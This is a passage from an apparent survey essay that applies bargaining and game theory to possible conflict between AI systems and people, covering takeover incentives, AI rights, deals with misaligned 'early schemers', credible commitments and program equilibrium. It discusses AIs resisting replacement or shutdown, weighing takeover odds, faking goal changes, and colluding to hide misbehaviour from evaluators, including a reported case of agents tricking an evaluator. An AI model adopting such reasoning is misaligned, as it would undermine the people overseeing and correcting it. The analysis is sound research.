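If δ is 0.99 and s is 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The AI takes over whenever C is less than 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps' reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown. If δ is 0.9 and s is 10%, it would give up only 3.74 steps' reward. When C is 0, the AI prefers takeover if δ is greater than 1/(1 + √s), which is 0.91 for a shutdown risk of 1%. As in the earlier models where victory removes a rival for good, patience makes fighting more attractive.

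Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will fight unless people have aligned it well or built institutions that restrain it. But this conclusion rests on a model in which takeover always succeeds and cooperation never earns the AI anything beyond its usual reward. If takeover instead succeeds with probability p, failure leaves the AI with nothing, and the attempt itself uses up no reward, then attempting takeover is worth 99p. Fighting is then the better choice only if p is above 50.25/99, or about 0.51. If the attempt also uses up 20 steps' reward, the threshold rises to about 0.71.

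A lower risk of shutdown or a payment for cooperating raises this threshold. Saklakov also assumes that the AI earns no more after a takeover than before, which understates its incentive to fight. If the AI could double its reward by using what it took from people, the threshold would fall by half. The table assumes a free takeover and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success the AI needs | Needed if people add 25% to its reward | Needed if takeover doubles its reward |
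| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% | 21% | 8% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% | 63% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% | Never worthwhile | 46% |

The values in the last column could be much lower. An AI that expected a takeover to multiply its reward by a million would attempt one even if it were almost certain to fail. An AI's wants, which Saklakov's model omits, therefore matter at least as much as its fear of shutdown.

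Saklakov also claims that an AI with no aversion to harming people will have a positive incentive to take over for almost any reward function. He bases this on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that in many decision problems the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. But an AI that prefers to avoid shutdown can still lose more than it gains by taking over to prevent it. In one of Saklakov's own examples, an AI with a δ of 0.9 and a 10% shutdown risk would lose by taking over at a cost of 5.

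### Why Goldstein expects war

Even when an AI would do better by fighting than by keeping its present position, a settlement should be better for both sides than war. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) uses the bargaining theory of war to ask what would prevent such a settlement. He considers AIs with roughly human abilities that can reason strategically and whose goals conflict with people's. They wouldn't need their own government to fight, because they could wage a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing countries.

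Like Powell, he assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the stake. With even odds and a d of 0.2, both sides prefer any settlement that gives the AIs between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. (Goldstein's formula for the upper end is wrong, because it gives what people would expect from the war instead of the most they would leave the AIs.)

Goldstein argues that AIs and people are unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning. They would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Biological weapons may do nothing to machines, and people have little insight into how trained AIs reach their decisions. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 0.5 and people put theirs at 0.9, the AIs insist on 0.4 of the stake and people on 0.72, which adds up to more than the whole.

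These are mostly reasons why the outcome would be hard to predict. Goldstein accepts that this alone doesn't imply disagreement, since two sides that had no idea who would win might both call the odds even and settle. So his case depends on his reasons for expecting the two sides to make different errors. AIs may analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways, and both sides have a motive to bluff. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so feel certain that humans would win. The last reason seems the most plausible, because it requires only ordinary human overconfidence. People who were certain of winning would offer the AIs at most 0.2 of the stake, and AIs that gave themselves more than a 25% chance of winning would rather fight than accept that.

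Goldstein also worries that AIs will keep getting stronger. Developers can improve them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. People would then be the declining side and have a motive for preventive war. A compromise may itself change the balance of power, because an AI will be stronger in the next negotiation if people let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch.

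A sudden improvement in an AI's test scores doesn't necessarily mean a sudden improvement in its odds of winning a war. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the stake, patient humans would attack only to prevent their chance of winning from falling by more than 25 percentage points. Humans can also stop improving their rival, because they are the ones building it. A declining state usually lacks this option, which is far less destructive than war. For this reason, Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities. Competing companies and governments would have to agree on such limits.

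### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also fears that a war between AIs and people would escalate. He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. This is a stag hunt, and each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

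Schelling argued that opponents can coordinate on restraint without an agreement if some stopping point, which he called a focal point, is obvious to both. People trying to guess the same number without talking tend to choose 1, and armies may stop at a coastline or avoid nuclear weapons for similar reasons. Many of these limits work because they apply to both sides. If AIs have no civilians, people can't offer to spare them in exchange for the safety of their own. Data centres may also be inside human cities, so people could not attack the data centres without endangering the cities.

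Goldstein lists missing focal points as a cause of war, but their absence mainly affects how destructive a war becomes. Expecting a more destructive war should make both sides more willing to settle. In the example with even odds, increasing d from 0.2 to 0.5 widens the range of acceptable shares from 0.4–0.6 to 0.25–0.75. The lack of focal points may therefore make war less likely but more destructive if it happens.

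His remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AIs work, and building AIs that analyse information as people do. He suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military AIs, publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, or giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests including AIs in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight each other.

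Some of these remedies work against each other. A territory would give the two sides a border to respect, but it would also give AIs a base from which to organise, and Goldstein elsewhere proposes making it harder for AIs to act together. More accurate tests would reduce disagreement about the present odds, but they might also convince people that AIs were about to overtake them, which would strengthen the motive to attack now.

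### Giving AIs the right to trade

Goldstein also favours trade, because it gives both sides more to lose from a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making such trade possible by giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them.

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives the company, and perhaps the government, a reason to act faster. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to permanently disable the other.

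The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, can illustrate why they reject some simpler reforms. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would help the AI only by making people worse off. Both sides would prefer peace only if each got more than the 5 it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent, but peace produces only 6 in total. People would also have trouble convincing AIs that humans would respect a right that went against human interests as AIs became more powerful.

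Trade adds to the total. Suppose that each side gains an extra t every year as long as neither attacks. Peace is then worth

3 + t/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.95, any t above 0.1 makes peace better than attacking a peaceful opponent. A small amount of trade each year can be enough because attacking also gives up the trade in all later years.

Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by remaining peaceful. If t is 0.15, peace is worth 6, and each side should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If t is 0.5, peace is worth 13 and the required probability falls to 11%. Enough trade therefore makes peace possible between sides that trust each other very little, though it doesn't guarantee it.

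Salib and Goldstein have in mind contracts for ordinary exchanges, in which people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. A contract that simply banned war would be useless because the victim would no longer be able to sue. The right to property would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would discourage others from damaging it. Corporations already have such rights. Giving them to AIs could also make it possible to impose legal duties on AIs, because a court could take away their property.

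But property can make an AI more dangerous. In their report for Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill point out that the huge payment a risk-neutral AI would demand might leave it well placed to seize everything else. Ceding strategic territory creates the same problem, because the territory makes its new owner stronger.

Thornley and MacAskill think the danger would be small if developers had trained AIs to be risk-averse, because very small payments would then be enough. They compare the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine does little to help them stage a coup, but it may make them less inclined to try. This is a good argument for paying AIs a modest wage, but a weaker one for letting them accumulate unlimited wealth, which could do much more to help them fight.

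### Promises that an AI could believe

A wage prevents a rebellion only if the AI expects to receive it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a lot of control over what AIs remember and perceive. An AI may therefore suspect that people have faked the evidence of their good faith. Thornley and MacAskill add that developers and users will probably make many fake offers, which would make AIs doubt the real ones. An AI may also wonder whether anyone will honour an old promise after society has changed radically.

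They describe a range of possible assurances. Individuals could make personal promises. Companies could adopt policies of honesty towards AIs or set up teams to pay them. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to carry out reasonable requests from AIs. The most far-reaching option is to give AIs the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Actually paying AIs would also create a record that later AIs could examine.

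Legal rights reassure an AI only if it trusts the courts. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) develops a scheme, suggested by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, that relies more on particular people to keep their word. In the kind of deal Nardo has in mind, an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, and people promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it kept its promise and will spend the payment acceptably.

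An AI with bad alternatives may accept a deal even if it doubts that people will keep their side. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) discusses misaligned AIs that conspire against people but have no reasonable chance of taking over. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. This gives it a motive to fight while it can, but its chance of winning is already poor. If that chance is 2%, it might accept a promise that it thinks people have only a 10% chance of keeping, provided that it values what is promised more than a fifth as much as a successful takeover. In return, it could reveal that it is misaligned and help people deal with more dangerous AIs.

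The opportunity may not last long. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could do all AI research and development without people. By then, it would probably be better at planning a takeover, and people would have lost much of their oversight.

Salamon expected AIs to put more trust in small promises that people could keep quickly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly favours deals that people can verifiably complete soon. It argues that credibility is an easier problem than earlier writers expected.

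Once an AI has received a quick one-time payment, however, it has nothing left to lose from that deal by rebelling. A regular wage avoids this because rebellion always puts the next payment at risk. Short deals are also better suited to work that people can check quickly, such as revealing a security flaw, than to advice on how to align a more powerful AI, which may take years to judge. Short deals can establish a record of honesty, but people would still need longer promises for some of the most valuable work.

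### When the AI has little to fear

Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. He says that models of conflict do not apply to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the losses from fighting shrink as the difference in power grows. Salib and Goldstein also focus on AIs of moderate power.

The reason for this limit is easy to see in the notation for a disputed stake. Suppose that an AI holds a share q and that peaceful trade with people is worth a further v to it. The AI keeps the peace when

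v > p − c_A − q.

If an AI holds 90% of the stake, has a 95% chance of winning all of it, and would lose the equivalent of 5% of it by fighting, its expected payoff from fighting is 90%. It already holds that much, so any gain from trade makes peace better. If its chance of winning rises to 99% and its loss from fighting falls to 2%, trade must be worth more than 7% of the stake. If it is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, trade must be worth more than 10%, the entire share people hold.

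The usual economic case for trade does not show that people could offer this much. It relies on comparative advantage, which means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 units of research or make 100 repairs, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or make 2 repairs. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it makes, so it would gain by trading anything less than 20 units for an hour of a person's repair work.

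But people need food, land and energy. If the AI could use the resources that support one person to produce another 50 units of research an hour, it would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Comparative advantage implies that the AI can gain by trading with people who exist, but it could still gain more by replacing them.

Salib and Goldstein reply that human labour may remain valuable for longer than many people expect. Humans may continue to be better than AIs at some tasks, and even once they aren't, AIs may have more valuable things to do with their time. This is a good reply to the claim that trade will soon end. But it doesn't show that an AI would gain more from trade than from fighting for human resources, unless the AI would still lose a lot by fighting or wants little more than it already has.

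Shulman and Salamon propose acting before AIs become that powerful. Salamon recommends looking for ways to increase AIs' power slowly. Thornley and MacAskill argue that people could make a deal with an AI early in its training, because even an AI that is eventually almost certain to win will have been less certain then. It might have worried that its training run would fail, that people were monitoring it, or that an apparent chance to escape was a test.

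An AI that makes a deal with people early on may break it as it grows more powerful. Some deals avoid this problem because the AI can't undo its part. For example, if it reveals that it is misaligned, people will still know this when it becomes stronger, and they can stop training it. But the AI could still break a promise to remain peaceful. This favours using early deals to get information and safety research over relying on them to restrain the same AI later.

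### When people would attack first

At first, people are likely to be the stronger side, and they may lose very little by switching off an AI. Saklakov extends his model to a game in which people can trust the AI or shut it down in advance. If the AI would not lose by taking over, people who know this will shut it down, and there is no peaceful equilibrium. If it would lose by taking over, peace is an equilibrium, but the two sides may still attack each other if each expects the other to. Even a harmless AI risks being shut down if people can't tell that it is harmless, and Saklakov notes that checking an AI's incentives may require an impractical amount of computation.

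Human suspicion that an AI will attack can also give it a reason to do so. In the earlier table, an AI with a 60% chance of a successful takeover and no extra payment cooperates if the shutdown risk is 0.1% per step, because it would need a 92% chance for takeover to be worthwhile. If nervous humans raise the risk to 1%, the required chance falls to 51%, so the AI attacks.

Leaders may have their own reasons to attack AIs. Goldstein suggests they could blame AIs for unemployment and start a war as a diversion, as some scholars believe Argentina's government did in the Falklands in 1982.

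Salib and Goldstein argue that trade would make people reluctant to destroy a valuable partner. This is less convincing when people can replace that partner. If one AI earns its company $10 million a year and a better-aligned replacement would earn $12 million, the company gains by switching off the first. The AI's contract and property rights could prevent this only if they also limited the company's power to shut it down, and people may not want to give up that power.

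A trust of the kind that Thornley and MacAskill mention could reduce how much the AI loses from shutdown, while still allowing people to shut it down. Suppose that when people shut down a cooperative AI, the trust spends money on the AI's goals, and the AI values this as much as 40 steps of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1%, the trust raises the value of cooperating from about 50 to 70. The AI would then need a 71% chance of success to attempt a takeover, instead of 51%.

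The trust would have to withhold payment if the AI rebelled, because otherwise the payment would also make a failed rebellion less bad for the AI. The trust would also work only for an AI whose goals people could pursue on its behalf. An AI that cared only about continuing to operate would gain nothing from it.

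## Binding commitments and mutual inspection

People's promise to pay an AI is more reliable if they set up a trust with a legal duty to pay it, because they can't easily go back on the promise. Many of the conflicts described earlier would disappear if the parties could bind themselves like this. In the two-year example of preventive war, A attacked because B would later have broken a treaty giving A 0.7 of the stake each year. If B could have made that treaty impossible to break, both would have done better than by fighting.

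A party can also bind itself to a demand. Schelling treated this as a basic bargaining tactic and defined a strategic commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström). If A can show that it cannot accept less than 0.7 of the stake, B must choose between accepting 0.3 and fighting. A gets better terms by giving up its ability to compromise, but B can use the same tactic.

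### Incompatible demands

Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute a stake worth 1. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.3, so each expects 0.2 from war. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to bind itself to a demand for 0.7 or stay flexible. Two flexible sides split the stake equally, and a flexible side gives in to a committed one. If both commit, their demands add up to 1.4, so they fight.

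| | B stays flexible | B demands 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| A demands 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |

This is a game of chicken. A does better to commit whenever it thinks B is less than two-thirds likely to do so. If each side thinks the other is 60% likely to commit, both commit and they fight. They agree about the odds of winning and the losses from fighting, and they could have signed an enforceable treaty. They fight because each had to decide whether to commit before it knew what the other would do.

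Schelling described the same problem with a buyer and a seller who know each other's limits. If they meet in person, whoever first makes a firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Baliga and Sjöström give a case from the 1750s, when the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to support their claims to it. Neither wanted a war, but local commanders acted in ways neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down.

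An attempt to commit can also fail, for example because a leader can retreat without losing much face. In a model by Vincent Crawford, each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the two sides fight only if both succeed. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found that if an attempt has a small cost, both sides will try, and each will demand the most that an uncommitted opponent would concede, which is 0.8 in the example above. If q is 0.5, the chance of war is 25%, and each side expects 0.425 before the cost of the attempt, instead of the 0.5 it would get if neither tried. If q is 0.9, the chance of war is 81%, and each side expects only 0.26. More dependable commitments therefore make war more likely in this dispute, although they would have averted the preventive war.

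### Programs that read each other's code

A side could avoid some of these clashes by making its commitment depend on the other side's. Computer programs can express such conditions exactly. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players choose programs that can read one another's code before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses his solution to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how much conditional commitments can change the outcome.

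Each player submits a program and cannot change it afterwards. Each program receives the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both players submit Tennenholtz's program, the codes match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program detects a mismatch and defects, so A gets at most 1. The same holds for B. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium.

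In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, A should defect because its choice has no effect on B's. Here A can't change its action without changing its code, and B's program responds to that code. A can no longer get 5, the payoff for defecting while B cooperates, because B's program won't cooperate with a program that defects. The players don't need a court to enforce cooperation or a second round in which to retaliate. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

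Exact matching is fragile. If B adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though both players meant to cooperate. Two developers working separately would almost never write the same text, so they would have to agree on every character in advance.

### Cooperation between different programs

A program can instead look for evidence of how the other program will behave. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no program can exploit DupocBot.

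Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. This may seem circular, since each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can therefore prove the statement, so both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this theory in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

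Another approach, a program by Caspar Oesterheld, uses simulation. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With an ε of 0.05, one of the simulations cooperates unconditionally after about 20 steps on average, and every earlier simulation copies that choice. A program that always defects exploits this one only 5% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

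Real agents may not see each other's full code. Suppose that A cooperates unless it detects that B is going to defect, and that it detects this with probability r. B then expects 5(1 − r) + r from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it cooperates if

r ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

This is the same threshold as for the discount factor in the repeated game, because the chance of detection deters defection here as the fear of later punishment did there. False alarms would raise the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues study a more general version, in which each program receives a belief about the other program instead of the other's code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged as more successful programs became more common.

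Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger as well as an opportunity. Some plans for controlling AIs have one AI check another's work. If each AI is tempted to report the other but both would do better if neither did, cooperating means hiding their misbehaviour from people. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents of 2026, which describe AI agents working together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This shows that AIs can cooperate against the people testing them, though not that the agents read each other's code. Letting AIs inspect each other may therefore reduce conflict between them but also make them harder for people to control.

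### Learning to cooperate

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which consist of adjustable numbers and contain no readable rule such as "cooperate if the codes match". *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts program equilibrium to this case. Each player has an adjustable number, and a higher number makes it more likely to cooperate. Its chance of cooperating also responds to the other player's number, γ times as strongly as to its own. Each player repeatedly changes its number in whichever direction increases its own payoff.

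Suppose that both players start by cooperating half the time, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If A becomes slightly more likely to cooperate and B doesn't change, A loses 1.5 times the increase in its probability of cooperating. If B becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, A gains 3.5 times the increase in B's probability. When A raises its probability, B's rises by γ times as much, so A gains overall if γ is greater than 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Above that threshold, purely selfish learning moves both players towards cooperation at first.

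This result assumes that each player has full access to the other's number and can't ignore it. In another experiment, Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with no response to each other did not reliably learn to cooperate. Selfish learning may therefore be able to preserve a link between two agents but not create one.

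Language models can write and read ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

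Agents based on another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, the agents could study the opponent's code and rewrite their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and much less later. Most of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from ordinary retaliation within each game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AIs would reach a program equilibrium in a one-shot game.

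Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the results to simulate which kinds of agent would spread over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents instructed to cooperate was stable, but so was one instructed to deceive. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that maximised their own payoff took over.

### Why capable AIs might still fight

One might expect very capable AIs to avoid wasteful wars if they could make binding promises and prove what they know. Clifton examines this hope in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni. (AGIs are AIs with general abilities comparable to or greater than people's.) The series divides the causes of conflict between rational agents into four main groups.

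| Cause | Can better technology remove it? | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents can't commit to a settlement | Yes, if they can make binding commitments | They may be able to fight before they can make such commitments |
| The agents can't or won't disclose private information | Yes, if they can verify it and control how others use it | Some information may be too complex to verify |
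| The agents miscoordinate, for example by making incompatible demands | Only partly | They still have to make some choices without knowing the other's |
| At least one agent has conflict-seeking preferences | No | It may prefer fighting to any settlement the other would accept |

Fearon's theory already contains the first two causes. Clifton adds miscoordination because rational agents may fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium even if one exists. Conflict-seeking preferences include spite and a refusal to forgive. An agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers behaves as if it had committed to a demand, although it never chose to commit.

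Clifton argues that the four groups, together with a few implausible exceptions, cover every case in which expected utility maximisers fight. The biased leaders in Jackson and Morelli's model fit the last group, because both expect to benefit from the war. The groups don't cover AIs that reason badly, and the first very capable AIs may well make mistakes about each other.

Technology might not remove even the first two causes in time. An AI that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Early AIs may also be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another. And the only way to learn how willing a very complex opponent is to fight may be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computation.

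Partial progress on commitment could increase conflict. Clifton points out that agents may make more threats if their threats become more credible, and that some of those threats will fail and lead to fights. In the model of failed commitments, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 had a similar effect. Working on commitment is therefore riskier without also working on ways to avoid incompatible commitments.

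The last cause depends mainly on how developers train AIs. Clifton warns that rewarding an AI for doing better than its opponents gives it a reason to harm them, even if that leaves it worse off too. Developers could look for training environments that do this and change them before AIs come to prefer conflict.

### Disclosing information on conditions

An agent may be able to prove how strong it is and still have good reason not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with a country that has a secret weak point. If it lets inspectors in to measure its strength, they will also discover the weak point.

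In the earlier ultimatum, a strong B would win 50% of the time and a weak B 30%, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A thinks B is probably weak and demands 0.8, so a strong B fights and each side expects 0.4. Suppose that a sneak attack on B's weak point would cost B 0.15 and gain A 0.05. Without an inspection, A would have to guess between two possible locations, and a wrong guess would cost it 0.1, so it would not attack. If a strong B let the inspectors in, it might be offered half the stake, but a sneak attack would then leave it with only 0.35, so it does better to keep them out and fight for an expected 0.4.

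In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B's program reveals its information only if A's program commits to leaving the weak point alone and dividing the stake by an agreed rule. Suppose the rule gives A 0.5 if B is strong and 0.8 if B is weak. Both sides then get 0.5 instead of 0.4 when B is strong, and the same 0.8 and 0.2 as before when B is weak. A weak B can't pretend to be strong, because A's program checks what B's program discloses.

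They prove that agents with these abilities always have an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted. This is consistent with Fey and Ramsay's result that uncertainty about strength can leave some risk of war under every bargaining procedure, because that result depends on a weak side being able to pretend to be strong.

If the two sides in the earlier example can verify each other's strength, they can divide the stake equally when they are equally strong and give the stronger side 0.75 of it when they are not. Neither side then has a reason to fight, because a strong side expects 0.625 from this agreement and 0.55 from war, while a weak side expects 0.375 from the agreement and 0.25 from war.

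The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but many rules could support one. If A's program accepts only one rule and B's accepts only another, their demands are again incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would need to agree on a rule or be flexible about which one they use.

### Checking that the code is real

All these results assume that the code an agent shows controls its behaviour. If B could show A a cooperative program and secretly run one that always defects, B would get 5 instead of 3. A could do the same, so showing code would be no more convincing than making a promise, and both would defect.

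DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to using their method. A second obstacle they name is that an agent's code may contain its private information, so showing the code could reveal what the agent wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. They suggest storing the private information separately from the code that makes decisions.

Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what both agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. This protects secrets, but it doesn't prove that each copy matches the agent outside. An agent could submit an honest copy and keep a dishonest version elsewhere.

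A trusted third party could run both agents on its own computers and certify their code. But if such a party existed, it could enforce an ordinary contract instead, which might be simpler. To certify the agents, it would also have to know about every other copy of each one, including offline copies that could start later. More capable AIs may find better ways both to verify code and to fake it, and nobody yet knows which will improve faster.

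Even genuine code may be hard to understand. A commitment may be encoded in the complex parameters of a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs could interpret each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it. The detection model is somewhat encouraging because cooperation in it doesn't require certainty. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a 50% chance of catching a cheat is enough. If the payoff for cheating were 21 instead of 5, the required chance would be 90%.

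### Changing one's own goals

An AI might also become trustworthy by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was powerful. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than it would if they switched it off.

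The same device could prevent the two-year preventive war. Under the treaty, B could gain at most 0.7 in the second year by taking A's share. If B changed its goals so that breaking the treaty would feel worse than losing 0.7, it would keep the treaty, and A would have no reason to attack. Measured by its original goals, B's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

Miller and colleagues identify three conditions for an AI to change its own goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its new goals at least partly. An AI far stronger than everyone else has little to fear from them and doesn't meet the second condition, so this kind of commitment doesn't help people restrain it.

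The third condition raises the problem of verification again. An AI would do even better if it could only pretend to change, or hide a mechanism that later restored its old goals. Others would suspect this and trust it less. Even an AI that had sincerely changed might have to search its own code for a mechanism that its earlier self had hidden and then erased all memory of.

A change that builds trust in one dispute can also leave the AI worse off in another. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell. A defending AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals weakness. If destruction of the castle means a loss of 10 and a raid means a loss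 of 2, an AI known to be honest loses 5 on average, while one known to lie loses only 2.

An AI could also change its goals to get a better deal. Suppose two AIs must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one changes its goals so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, they get nothing. Self-modification can therefore cause the same clash as the two demands for 0.7, and it may be harder to undo because neither AI wants to compromise anymore.

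### Making the fight less destructive

If agents can't rule out incompatible demands, they could agree on a less destructive way to settle them. In the game where each side may demand 0.7, they might replace war with a contest that gives each the same even chance of winning but lowers each side's payoff by only 0.05. Each side's expected payoff from a clash would then be 0.45 instead of 0.2.

A serious drawback of this simple replacement is that each side now does better by demanding 0.7 whatever the other does, so they always clash. A side that would have won 0.7 from a flexible opponent now gets only 0.45. Making fights less harmful can therefore make them more common and may leave some parties worse off.

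In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. Each side has an agent bargain on its behalf and tells the agent to make the same demands it would make if incompatible demands still led to war. If the demands are incompatible, the agents hold the less destructive contest instead. Since the demands don't change, every peaceful outcome stays the same, and both sides do better when the demands are incompatible. The improvement is safe because neither side has to predict what the agents will demand.

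Before this change, the game has an equilibrium in which each side demands 0.7 with probability two-thirds. They fight 44% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 0.37. If their agents keep demanding 0.7 at the same rate but settle clashes by the less destructive contest, each side's expected payoff rises to 0.48.

Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. Clifton's example is an AI that takes a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against something its overseer values. If someone carries out the cloud threat, the result is harmless simulated clouds. The AI must treat both kinds of threat equally, because if it gave in more readily to threats about clouds, it would attract more of them, and if it gave in less readily, people would go back to threatening what its overseer values.

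Both devices depend on the agents following unusual instructions, and each side has a reason to cheat. If A secretly told its agent how little harm a clash would really do, the agent would always demand 0.7, and A's expected payoff would rise from 0.48 to 0.53. B would therefore need to inspect A's agent before accepting the arrangement. As Clifton notes, Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose, so it could limit the damage from incompatible demands only between agents that had already solved much of the verification problem.

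## Whether relative strength predicts fighting in wars, laboratory games and language models

If the choice to fight depends on payoffs, knowing which side is stronger should not be enough to predict a fight. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on wars between states, on students in laboratories and on language models.

### Wars between equal and unequal states

Organski's followers think war is more likely between equals, especially if one is overtaking the other, while balance-of-power theorists think it is more likely between unequal rivals. Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that the balance of power should make no difference, because a stronger side will demand more and its rival will concede more.

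The best-known evidence that war is more likely between equals comes from *The War Ledger* (1980), in which Organski and Jacek Kugler examined 20 cases of rivalry between leading powers. Five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking a rival of about equal strength led to a major war, and none of the other ten did. The sample is small, and countries drawn into the same world war are not independent evidence.

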